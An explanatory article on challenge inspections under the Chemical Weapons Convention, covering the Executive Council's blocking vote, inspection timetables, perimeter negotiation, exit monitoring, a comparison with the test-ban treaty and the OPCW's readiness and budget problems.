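# Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspected state's duty to demonstrate compliance

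## What the Convention bans and how it is verified

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty that forbids its member states to make, keep or use chemical weapons and obliges them to destroy any they have. States first signed it in 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. Nearly every country is a member. The tallies in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) add up to 193 member states at the end of May 2025. Four countries were not members in September of that year, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. Israel had signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not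 signed it.

Most OPCW inspections take place at sites that governments have declared. Under Article IX of the Convention, a member state (the requesting state) that suspects another (the inspected state) of a breach can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. This is called a challenge inspection. The inspected state must admit the inspectors and demonstrate its compliance while they are there.

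### What the ban covers

Under Article I, each member state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or use chemical weapons, to pass them to anyone, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do any of this. It must destroy its chemical weapons, its factories for making them, and any it abandoned on another member's territory. Soldiers may not use riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may use them domestically.

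According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development*, "never under any circumstances" means that a state may not answer a chemical attack in kind, even if the attacker never joined the treaty. The ban also covers civil wars and state-sponsored terrorism. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only use in war and left countries free to own the weapons. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised during the negotiations and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, judges in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that governments' reservations had largely reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use chemical weapons first. He treats the ban on possession as the Convention's main addition.

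Whether a chemical counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended use. The definition in Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* covers every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient used to make a toxic chemical). It exempts those the holder intends for a permitted purpose, as long as the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone. Specialists call this intended-use test the General Purpose Criterion.

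The test keeps the ban from going out of date, since it covers any new poison as soon as someone makes it for a weapon. It also makes compliance harder to check. Chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb, so an inspector who has identified the contents of a tank still has to ask what the chemical is for and whether that kind of plant needs so much. Hardware is easier to classify. Bombs, canisters and spray tanks designed specifically to spread poison count as chemical weapons even when empty, while an ordinary artillery piece that could fire a gas shell does not.

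### Who decides what

The Conference of the States Parties consists of all the members, each with one vote. It meets every year, adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council and appoints the Director-General. It seeks consensus on matters of substance, but if another 24 hours of negotiation do not produce one, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The Conference can also take the most serious measures in the treaty. It can suspend the rights of a member that ignores a request to correct a breach, recommend collective measures to the other members, and bring a grave case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The collective measures do not include force, which, as Trapp notes, remains the Security Council's prerogative.

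The Executive Council is smaller than the Conference and meets more often. The Conference elects the Council's 41 members to two-year terms by region: nine from Africa, nine from Asia, five from Eastern Europe, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean, ten from Western Europe and other states, and one that alternates between Asia and the Latin America and Caribbean region. The Council monitors compliance from day to day and can ask a state to correct a problem by a set date. A decision of substance normally requires two thirds of all members (28 votes), so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

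The Council can stop a challenge inspection before it starts, and it reviews the result afterwards. It is less clear who makes the final judgment on compliance. According to Trapp, some negotiators insisted that each state would assess compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. He infers from the voting rules that the Council does have this power.

The Technical Secretariat consists of the Director-General, the inspectors and other staff, none of whom may take instructions from a government. It establishes facts and leaves political and legal judgment to the Council. If inspectors have a doubt that they cannot resolve with the state concerned, the Secretariat must tell the Council. The Secretariat cannot order a challenge inspection on that ground, because Article IX gives only member states the right to request one.

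The Secretariat also depends on those states for its money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), a Reuters report, says that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states in November 2026 that a quarter of the €83 million annual budget was missing. Unpaid American contributions were the main cause, and the OPCW thought it might have to pause work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

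### Three kinds of on-site work

Routine inspections start with a state's declarations. Within 30 days of joining, a state has to declare any chemical weapons it holds, with their exact locations and quantities, any factory that has made them since 1946, and any laboratories and test sites it built mainly to develop them. Each year it also declares the civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern, which the Convention sorts into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

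Inspectors then visit the declared sites and compare what they find with the state's declaration. They monitor Schedule 1 facilities most closely, using systematic inspections and instruments kept on site. For plants that handle Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, they combine site visits with checks of the reported data.

By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections connected with chemical weapons and 4,891 at industrial sites in more than 80 countries. Member states had by then destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Member states had also declared 97 weapons factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

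A state that suspects another of breaching the Convention may request a challenge inspection of any facility or location on the other state's territory, or in any other place under that state's jurisdiction or control. The U.S. government interprets this to include ships and aircraft under the state's flag, its military bases abroad and territory it occupies. The inspection may be used only to settle a question about a possible breach, so the team gathers facts on one stated concern and has no general right to search. The inspected state has no right to refuse the inspection.

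An investigation of alleged use starts from an event, such as a reported gas attack on a village. Investigators try to establish whether anyone used chemical weapons and, if possible, where the weapons came from. A state can trigger an investigation by requesting a challenge inspection, which then follows Part XI of the Verification Annex, the binding annex that holds the inspection rules, instead of Part X. A state that believes it is under chemical attack, or under threat of one, can also ask the OPCW for assistance under Article X of the Convention. The Director-General must then open an investigation within 24 hours and complete it within 72 hours, unless it needs more time. If the suspected user is not a member of the Convention, the request goes through the UN Secretary-General, who has his own investigation mechanism and can draw on the OPCW's resources.

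### Why routine inspection misses a hidden site

Routine inspectors visit only the sites that the inspected government has declared. If the government leaves out a laboratory or a bunker, no routine inspection will take place there. Inspectors may notice that the declared figures do not add up, but the routine rules give them no right to enter an undeclared building to investigate.

A treaty on missiles can rely on counting, because missiles are few and fairly easy to detect. Trapp explains that counting seldom works for chemicals, except for declared stockpiles and specialised weapons-making equipment. Elsewhere, inspectors have to use risk assessment and spot checks. Routine checks on industry also mainly follow the three schedules, although the ban covers every toxic chemical. A state that developed a new agent for war would break the Convention, but the agent might not be on any schedule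 and so would not be routinely checked. States also do not have to declare weapons that they buried on their territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

Syria is the clearest case of full inspections based on an incomplete declaration. It joined the Convention in 2013, and more than 1,300 tons of declared chemical agents were removed from the country or sent for destruction. In January 2016 the Secretariat verified that none of the declared weapons remained, but it was never able to verify that the declaration was accurate and complete. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) refers to numerous gaps, discrepancies and inconsistencies that the organisation uncovered over 11 years, but inspectors can know that a declaration is incomplete without knowing where to look.

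The position changed when the Assad government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities promised to cooperate. The Secretariat made many trips in 2025 to visit undeclared sites, take samples and interview officials of the old regime. Information about one location came in August 2025 from the old regime's chemical weapons experts (OPCW, 2026). Poor security delayed the visit until the Syrian authorities supplied the details for a safe deployment in January 2026. Some of the undeclared items there could count as chemical weapons. Later that year, when the declared stockpile had been gone for ten years, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014.

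Syria opened its archives after a civil war and a change of government, and few states will ever open theirs in that way. No one can infer from Syria's record, or from routine inspections, how common hidden sites are elsewhere.

### Two burdens and an unused power

A challenge inspection can reach such a site because the requesting state chooses the place and is not limited to declared sites. The inspection also puts the inspected state in the position of a party to a dispute, and lawyers distinguish two burdens that such a party may carry. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a disputed point. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the point unsettled.

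The Convention requires the inspected state to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance, but it does not mention by name either the burden of production, which is the duty to supply evidence, or the burden of persuasion, which falls on the side that loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a tenant wants her deposit back and the landlord claims that she scratched the floor. If she has to hand over the photographs she took on the day she left, she carries the burden of production. If the photographs are too dark to settle the question and the landlord must still return the money, he carries the burden of persuasion.

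Under the Convention, the accusing state can choose any site in the country it suspects, and that country must let the inspectors in and help to answer the accusation. In July 2025, however, the Director-General reported to the Council that no member state had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997. According to the OPCW note, none had requested an investigation of alleged use either.

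In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General called the growing number of alleged chemical attacks a matter of great concern. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, the United Kingdom accused Russia of violating Article I, citing a 2018 nerve agent attack on British soil and the use of riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Seven years after the 2018 attack, the Director-General reported that there had still been no challenge inspections.

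## The request and the Executive Council's power to stop it

A challenge inspection starts with a request from one government and goes ahead without an approval vote unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The rules are in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, discusses this "red light" formula and concludes that an inspection would take place almost automatically once a state had requested it.

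### Before the request

A government that suspects a breach can request an inspection without first asking the other state about it. Under Article IX, member states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve doubts by exchanging information, and a state that receives a clarification request has 10 days to answer. But the same paragraph of the article preserves every member's right to request an inspection. The U.S. government concludes in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* that a state need not exhaust bilateral talks before requesting one.

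According to Asada, developing countries read the paragraph as requiring clarification first, with a challenge inspection as the last resort, while developed countries regard clarification as optional. He thinks the developed countries are right about the law, although he finds some legitimacy in the other view. The wording leaves the choice to the requesting state. A written exchange might clear up a misunderstanding without an inspection, but it would also reveal the accuser's suspicions to a guilty government and give it up to 10 days to hide evidence.

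Under Part X, the requesting state may also, but need not, ask the Director-General to confirm that the Technical Secretariat could act immediately. If the Director-General cannot confirm this on the spot, he or she must tell the state as soon as possible when a team is likely to be available. The Director-General answers these enquiries in the order they arrive, and can ask the Council for help if the Secretariat can no longer keep up.

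### What the request must contain

The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request has to include at least the following:

- the state to be inspected and, if the site is in another country, the host state;
- the point of entry, where the inspectors will arrive;
- the size and type of the site;
- the suspected breach, including the provisions of the Convention at issue, the nature and circumstances of the breach, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion;
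- the name of the observer whom the requesting state wants to send.

The host state matters because a government may control a site in another country. Asada's example is the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Cuba or another member state could request an inspection there. Either way, the United States would be the inspected state, and Cuba, as host, would have to support the inspectors. If the host has not joined the Convention, it owes the inspectors nothing, and the inspected state must take "all necessary measures" to get them in. If the inspected state fails, it must show that it took those measures. Asada accepts that it was legally impossible for the drafters to close this gap.

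The list does not include the exact location. The requesting state may supply it later, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. The Council must receive the location by the same deadline.

When the requesting state names the site, it must be as specific as possible. Part X requires a site diagram tied to a reference point, with coordinates to the nearest second if possible. A second of latitude is about 31 metres, so this is precise enough to identify a large building. If possible, the requesting state also provides a map and draws the requested perimeter. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building, and the same distance outside any fence the requesting state wants to include. It may not cut through an existing security fence. If the perimeter breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw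 it and the request remains valid.

Holding back the location helps preserve surprise. As the U.S. government points out, an inspected state with a seat on the Council learns of the request as soon as the other members do. A state without a seat may hear nothing until the 12-hour notice arrives, possibly days later. If the location is still missing, a Council member knows that another state has accused it, and of what, but not where the inspectors will go. The request does give the size and type of the site, though, so a government with only one secret laboratory of that description could guess the location.

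### How much evidence is enough

"All appropriate information" could mean everything the requesting state knows or only what it can reasonably share. The U.S. government takes the narrower view that a state does not have to provide all the information behind its concern, and in particular does not have to hand over sensitive intelligence. Requiring full disclosure could expose a government's sources, because the Director-General forwards the request to the state under suspicion.

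Article IX also requires the requesting state to keep its request within the scope of the Convention, refrain from unfounded requests and take care to avoid abuse. But neither Article IX nor the list in Part X sets a standard of proof. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which Asada discusses because it protects private property owners against unreasonable searches, requires "probable cause" and an oath or affirmation before a judge issues a warrant. A state requesting a challenge inspection takes no oath, and no judge decides whether its evidence is sufficient.

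The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and immediately checks that it contains the required items, but does not decide whether the concern behind it is well founded. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting state complete the request, and preparations begin once it is in order. A request based on a doubtful rumour would therefore pass if the requesting state had set out the rumour, named the provisions at issue and supplied the other required items.

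Asada points out that the evidence a requesting state needs in practice depends on the Council's voting rule. If a request needed the Council's approval, the state would have to convince most of the members. Under the actual rule, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of them find the request improper. A state can therefore succeed with fairly little evidence, but it risks the Council finding after the inspection that it abused its right to request one and considering whether it should bear some of the cost.

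### The blocking vote

The Council can stop the inspection if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members decide that it is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision, although the U.S. government notes that they can still attend the meeting if they are Council members. If the vote succeeds, preparations stop and no one takes the request further. Otherwise the inspection proceeds, even if the Council does not meet.

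The Executive Council can stop an inspection if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention, but not because it is unfounded, even though Article IX tells states to refrain from unfounded requests. A request made in good faith on the word of one defector who later turns out to be lying would be unfounded, but it would be hard to call it frivolous. A request to look for uranium centrifuges would be clearly beyond the scope of a treaty on chemical weapons. A third request in three months to inspect the same pharmaceutical plant, after two inspections that found nothing, would look abusive. The three grounds fit requests that are improper on their face, while inspectors are left to resolve suspicions that are weak but sincere.

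This arrangement was a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should take place, while the United States and others wanted automatic inspections. The Council's general voting rules were still unsettled late in the negotiations. De Guttry (1991), in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, reported that governments were discussing a Council of 15 to 35 members, that the Soviet Union strongly preferred consensus, and that Western states wanted majority votes. Negotiators chose majority voting, and Trapp cites the explanation that suspected breaches call for prompt decisions, which a consensus rule could easily block.

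The majority needed to stop an inspection is hard to reach. Three quarters of the Council's 41 members is 30.75, so it takes 31 votes. Asada stresses that members who abstain or stay away in effect support the inspection, because the majority is counted from all members. If neither state in the dispute has a seat, 11 members can save an inspection by abstaining or staying away. If inspections instead needed approval by the Council's normal two-thirds majority of 28, 14 members could prevent one in the same way.

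When one or both of the states in the dispute sit on the Council, they cannot vote, but it is unclear whether they still count towards "all its members". The threshold stays at 31 if they do and falls to 30 if they do not.

| States in the dispute with a Council seat | Members who may vote | Votes needed if the base stays at 41 | Votes needed if the base shrinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 41 | 31 | 31 |
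| One | 40 | 31 | 30 (three quarters of 40) |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 30 (three quarters of 39, rounded up) |

The wording favours calculating the majority from all 41 members. Article IX bars the requesting and inspected states from participating in the decision, but it does not suspend their membership of the Council. Commentators also support this reading, though only indirectly. Asada calculates the majority from the full membership, as does Trapp when he describes how the Council's majorities work. The U.S. government likewise stresses that majorities in the Council are based on its entire membership. These remarks concern members who could have voted but did not, so they do not settle how to count members who are barred from voting.

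There is a respectable argument for the smaller base, which leaves out both states. If the base stays at 41, every member that cannot vote makes it harder to stop the inspection. The inspected state would probably have voted to stop it, but its exclusion instead helps the inspection go ahead. The smaller base would remove that distortion, but it would also require reading "all its members" as "all its members except two", which the drafters could easily have written if they had meant it.

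Whether the majority is calculated from a base of 41 or 39 could decide a real dispute. The Western European and other states group, which includes the United States, has 10 of the 41 seats. According to the U.S. government, a political agreement within the group always gives one of these to the United States. Suppose Washington requested an inspection of a Council member from another region, and everyone outside the Western group wanted to stop it. With those two states excluded from the vote, nine Western members and 30 others would remain. The 30 votes would be just enough to stop the inspection if the base were 39, but one short if it were 41. The example is artificial, since regional groups do not have to vote as blocs, but it describes the kind of polarised case in which lawyers would start to argue about the base.

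### Twelve hours to judge a request

The Council has enough time to reject an obviously absurd request. A competent delegation can see within minutes that a request concerns the wrong kind of weapon, for example. It is much less clear that the Council could identify a request that looks plausible but was made in bad faith.

Part of the problem is that the Council may have to decide without knowing the location. It has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, but the requesting state may name the site later. If a request arrives at six on Friday evening, the Council can stop the inspection only until six on Saturday morning, and the requesting state could name the site on Sunday. If the site were an aircraft factory whose secrets that state had wanted for years, it would be too late for members to object. The location would help them most in judging whether a request is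 abusive.

The Council may also hear only one side. An inspected state without a seat on the Council might not learn of the request before the deadline for stopping the inspection. Even if another government tells it, the clarification procedure allows 10 days for a reply, so a written answer could arrive long after the deadline. The Article IX rules do not provide for a hearing, and the Council's deliberations are not allowed to delay the inspection.

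It would also be difficult to get 31 governments to vote to stop an inspection within 12 hours. Diplomats would normally want instructions from their capitals before they voted to protect a state accused of hiding chemical weapons. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist writing in the Thakur and Haru volume, thought that only about 25 member states were actively involved in the daily work of the OPCW at the time of its 2003 review conference. Most of the others lacked the resources to follow the details. That estimate is old, and the active states were not necessarily the ones on the Council. Still, the 12-hour limit demands a lot from delegations that struggle to keep up with ordinary business.

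The U.S. government, which had argued for automatic inspections, acknowledged that the short deadline and the high majority together could make an inspection difficult to stop. The vote is probably best understood as an emergency measure against obvious misuse, as it gives the Council no realistic chance to weigh evidence.

### The opposite rule in the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has still not entered into force, also lets a member request an inspection of another. The *Commentary on NIM for OSI under the CTBT* (2013), a guide from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to apply the treaty, classes these as challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council vote to stop an inspection, whereas the test-ban treaty requires its own Executive Council to approve one with at least 30 of 51 votes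 (Article IV, paragraph 46).

Thirty votes is more than a simple majority (26) but less than the two thirds (34) that this Council needs for most decisions of substance. Because the treaty sets a number of votes rather than a fraction, the dispute about the base does not arise. The requesting state and the state it accuses can take part in the discussion without voting, and the threshold stays at 30 whether or not they have seats on the Council.

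The same split of votes can produce different results in the two Councils. If 15 members of each Council support an inspection, 15 oppose it and the rest abstain, the chemical inspection goes ahead because stopping it takes 31 votes. The nuclear inspection does not take place because approving it takes 30.

The nuclear procedure also gives the Council more information to consider. According to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, a request must be based on data from the International Monitoring System, technical information that a state has lawfully collected by its own means, or both, so a defector's account alone would not be enough. The Director-General of the test-ban organisation sends the request to the accused state within six hours and immediately asks for an explanation, which the state must give within 72 hours. The Council receives that explanation and any further monitoring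 data before it decides. In the chemical procedure, by contrast, states may request an inspection without first seeking clarification.

The nuclear inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members votes within 72 hours to end it. The inspectors need separate majority approval from the Council to drill, or to stay for up to 70 days beyond the initial 60.

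The negotiators of the test-ban treaty knew the chemical precedent well. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the talks, describes an Australian proposal for a 41-member Council that drew directly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iran wanted 65 members. Morocco proposed a compromise of 45, which rose to 51 after African and European governments pressed for more seats. The nuclear powers and some other governments wanted guaranteed seats on the Council, which would be the main body deciding verification and compliance questions. A seat matters more when each inspection needs 30 votes in favor, but the competition for seats does not by itself explain why the negotiators required votes to approve an inspection rather than to stop one.

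The treaties suggest two likely reasons. The first is the kind of evidence available. A nuclear explosion can leave signals that a network of stations picks up, and every member state has access to the data, so a Council member can ask its own scientists whether a signal looks like a bomb or an earthquake. No comparable network detects a hidden nerve agent laboratory, so the evidence for a chemical inspection will often come from one government's intelligence service. If that government needed 30 votes, it might have to reveal its sources to win them. The second reason is the scale of a nuclear test inspection, which can last up to 130 days and may involve drilling. Governments might reasonably want a say before foreign inspectors arrive.

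Requiring an approval vote protects states from harassment and from rivals who use an accusation to get a look at a military site. It also gives the inspectors the backing of a broad group of governments, which could help if the inspected state obstructs them. But an accused state with enough supporters can prevent the inspection, and governments that would rather not take sides help it by abstaining.

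The blocking vote shifts that advantage to the requesting state. Asada argues that challenge inspections can deter violations only if one could realistically take place at any time, and a state that could count on its allies to withhold approval would have less to fear. Speed also matters, because a state can move files and drums of chemicals while diplomats debate. However, an innocent state may have to open a sensitive site because of a weak accusation that no one has examined. The Convention does not limit how many inspections a state can request or receive. It relies on managed access to protect an innocent state's secrets, and on the Council's review afterwards to discourage abuse.

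For chemical weapons, a blocking vote seems better than an approval vote. An approval vote works best when members can examine the evidence themselves, and they usually could not do so with a hidden chemical site. The weak point is that the Council has only 12 hours to block an inspection and may not learn the location until later. It could better judge whether a request was abusive if the 12 hours began only once it knew the location. This need not give the inspected state more notice than it gets now, unless that state had a seat on the Council.

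## The timetable, the perimeter and the exits

The inspected state must receive notice of the site's location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. If the site is undeclared, the state has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them in. The shortest permitted notice and the longest permitted delay total 120 hours, or five days. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets these deadlines. The notice can be longer than 12 hours, since Part X sets no latest arrival time and requires only that the team come "in the minimum time possible".

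### Five days at an undeclared site

Suppose a government learns at 6 a.m. on Monday that inspectors want to see an undeclared chemical works, and they land at 6 p.m. The government has until 6 p.m. on Tuesday to accept the requested perimeter or propose another. By 6 a.m. on Wednesday, 36 hours after the landing, it must have brought the team to the edge of the site. If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours. The government must give the inspectors access by 6 a.m. on Saturday, when both those 72 hours and the overall limit of 108 hours from the landing expire.

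The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries discussed a fictional case. In that case, the 84 hours began when the inspectors entered the site and ran without a break. By the same count, the inspectors at the chemical works would finish at 6 p.m. on the following Tuesday, eight and a half days after the notice.

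The 84 hours leave the team little time. The experts expected each inspector to spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight on reports and support work, and eight resting. The team's laboratory takes four to six hours to unpack, calibrate and test. Inspectors should collect samples at least 48 hours before the end to have results before they leave, which limits sampling to the first 36 hours. The Technical Secretariat estimated that a team could realistically collect and analyse at most about seven samples on site: two of soil or surface wipes, three of liquids and two of waste water.

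A quick agreement on the perimeter does not guarantee quick access. In the fictional case, the inspectors reached the agreed perimeter 33 hours after their advance party had landed, but their hosts made them wait outside until the 108 hours were up. According to Tucker, the U.S. Department of Defense considered the 108 hours an absolute right of the inspected state, though others disputed this. The text of Part X favours the critics, because it requires access "as soon as possible, but in any case not later than 108 hours" after arrival, which reads as a deadline rather than a right to wait.

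An honest government may still need much of that time to find out who owns the site, look for a usable map and lock away secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In the United States, officials also need a warrant if a private owner refuses access, and a separate one for each owner if there are several.

At declared sites the deadlines are much shorter. If the requested perimeter lies within the declared one, the declared perimeter becomes final without negotiation. The inspected state must bring the team there within 24 hours of its arrival. At weapons stores, weapons factories and certain declared industrial sites, the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan are then limited to three hours. At laboratories and test sites built mainly to develop chemical weapons, managed access must begin within 12 hours.

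| Latest time allowed, in hours | Undeclared site | Declared weapons store, weapons factory or listed industrial site | Declared weapons laboratory or test site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From arrival in the country to the perimeter | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| From arrival in the country to access | 108 | 27 | 36 |
| From the shortest notice to access | 120 | 39 | 48 |

For industry, "declared" here covers only the sites that Part X lists, which handle chemicals on the three schedules. A plant that a state has declared under other rules still falls under the slow timetable.

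### Where the boundary runs

An inspected state that rejects the requested perimeter has to propose an alternative that contains the whole of it. This requirement matters because the alternative automatically becomes the final perimeter if the two sides have not agreed within 72 hours of the inspectors reaching the site. Suppose the inspectors want to see a bunker at the north end of an army base. If the state could propose a perimeter that left the bunker out, it could exclude the bunker from the final perimeter by rejecting every compromise for three days. Since the alternative must contain the requested perimeter, holding out cannot shrink the inspection area, though it can enlarge it. Part X also requires access within both the requested and the final perimeter.

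Tucker suggests two reasons a state might still prefer a larger area. A wider boundary keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait outside, and it gives them more ground to search. A guilty state could also move incriminating objects out of the suspect buildings and hide them elsewhere within the new boundary. Without good intelligence on which buildings matter, the inspectors would find it very hard to locate the evidence.

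Part X is meant to limit this, but in softer language. The alternative perimeter "shall" include the whole requested perimeter, while it "should" bear a close relationship to it and normally run near any existing security barrier. The state should also meet at least two of three conditions: the alternative perimeter does not enclose a significantly larger area, it runs a short and uniform distance from the requested perimeter, or part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

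The 108-hour limit on access applies to the requested perimeter, and Part X sets no separate deadline for the ground between that line and a wider final perimeter. Inspectors are entitled to access there too, but they would have to negotiate the timing. If the state had moved drums from the bunker to a shed in that strip, the negotiation could delay inspectors' access to them.

The inspectors do not have to accept a bad proposal at once, but arguing takes time. In the fictional case, the hosts moved the boundary of a 700-acre chemical complex outwards to a highway, a railway and the far bank of a river. The Secretariat told the advance party to accept if the line followed the near bank instead. Moving the boundary had one advantage for the inspectors, because some of the strip in which they could work was then on public land.

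Inspectors may also check that the inspected state has brought them to the right place. Part X lets them use approved location-finding equipment and compare local landmarks with their maps.

### Who watches the gates

For the first 12 hours after the inspectors land, the inspected state does not have to record what leaves the site. With the shortest notice allowed, it will have known the location for a full day by the end of that period. It must then record every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can use traffic logs, photographs, video of the exits or chemical detection equipment supplied by the inspectors, or it can let some of the inspectors do the recording. The state gives its records to the team when the team reaches the perimeter.

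The OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", Tucker reports. A government that is hiding a weapons programme can leave a lorry out of the log. The workshop's answer was to send an advance party with one inspector for each entrance, plus one spare. A cooperative government could let them take up positions at once, but it may instead keep them at the point of entry until the rest of the team and the equipment have arrived, and then spend four to six hours examining the equipment.

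Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, up to 36 hours after they land, they take over the monitoring. They identify the vehicle exits, log the traffic, and photograph and film what comes out. They may go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check for other exits. They do all this within a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter.

Within the band, inspectors may also use monitoring instruments and take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent. They must point directional instruments inwards, and they need the inspected state's permission to enter any building in the band. At a declared facility, the state can choose whether the band runs inside the perimeter, outside it or on both sides.

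Inspectors may search vehicles leaving the site under managed access, and the state must account for any vehicle it does not fully open. They may not search people entering or leaving, vehicles entering, or personal passenger cars leaving. These exemptions spare employees a search on their way home and help keep the site running, since monitoring may not "unreasonably hamper or delay" normal operations.

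Inspectors may not search personal cars, which leaves an obvious gap. Tucker points out that staff could, at least in theory, use their cars to take out incriminating documents. Even the vehicles that inspectors may search can be too numerous to check. In a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

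### What could disappear

In the slowest case, inspectors get access 120 hours after notice is given. Nobody has to record the traffic for the first 24 hours. The inspected state records it for the next 24, and inspectors watch the gates for the last 72. A truckload of drums is therefore easiest to remove undetected on the first day. Cleaning inside the buildings can continue for all five days, because inspectors outside the perimeter have no right to see inside.

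The workshop's experts thought that a violator might have time to remove incriminating evidence. They did not expect inspectors to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and hoped at best for a "whiff of cordite", meaning a set of discrepancies that together strongly suggested a violation.

How much evidence remained would depend on what the state was hiding. A few flasks and a notebook could be taken away in a car. Dismantling a production line in five days would be much harder, let alone removing it without leaving gaps that the inspectors would ask about. Inspectors can also compare the official explanation with production records, log books, overtime sheets, purchase orders and invoices. A government can destroy or forge these, but forgeries have to be consistent with each other and with the equipment on the floor.

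Chemical residues are harder to predict. Tucker recommends sampling only where it is most likely to produce an informative result, but doesn't estimate how long traces would survive a determined clean-up. Washing chemicals down the drain might move them from the building into the effluent, which inspectors can sample from the band once they arrive. A state that began cleaning on the first day would have up to two days before inspectors reached the perimeter. The timetable therefore seems to give inspectors a reasonable chance of detecting a factory or a large stockpile, but a much poorer chance of detecting a small laboratory whose staff had prepared for an inspection.

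### Whether inspectors could get there

All these deadlines depend on the team being able to reach the country. When Tucker wrote, the Secretariat had no aircraft and had concluded that commercial flights were generally quickest and cheapest. In the fictional case, seats were so scarce that 30 inspectors had to take four flights over two days. The countdown began when the four-person advance party arrived, and the rest of the team landed the next day.

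Member states are supposed to make the practical arrangements in advance, and many have not. In a July 2025 note, the OPCW warned that the missing arrangements could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. Its figures for the end of May 2025 had hardly changed from those in its July 2024 note, except on flight clearances.

| Number of member states, out of 193 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
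| Had issued or promised two-year visas, or required none | 147 | 144 |
| Had not named a point of entry | 50 | 51 |
| Had given no record on radio frequencies | 109 | 107 |
| Had some arrangement for clearing unscheduled flights | 55 | 94 |

In May 2025, another 29 states had issued visas valid for a year or less, and 20 had not replied or had sent incomplete information. The 51 states without a point of entry pose a problem because a request for a challenge inspection has to name one. Radio frequencies matter because inspectors spread around a large perimeter need to talk to each other. None of these gaps makes an inspection impossible, and a cooperative government could fill them quickly, but a hostile one could use them to delay.

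The inspectors were better prepared. After a year without exercises, the Secretariat put 13 of them through challenge inspection and alleged-use scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025. It told the Council that it had maintained its readiness, but complained that the seven-year limit on staff contracts made it hard to retain the necessary skills. However, it can now rehire former inspectors.

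By November 2026 the budget shortfall had become the more urgent problem. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), Director-General Dallafior said that about €20 million in contributions was missing and that every division of the Secretariat would pause operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027. The pause included deployments to Syria, and the organisation had already spent an €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

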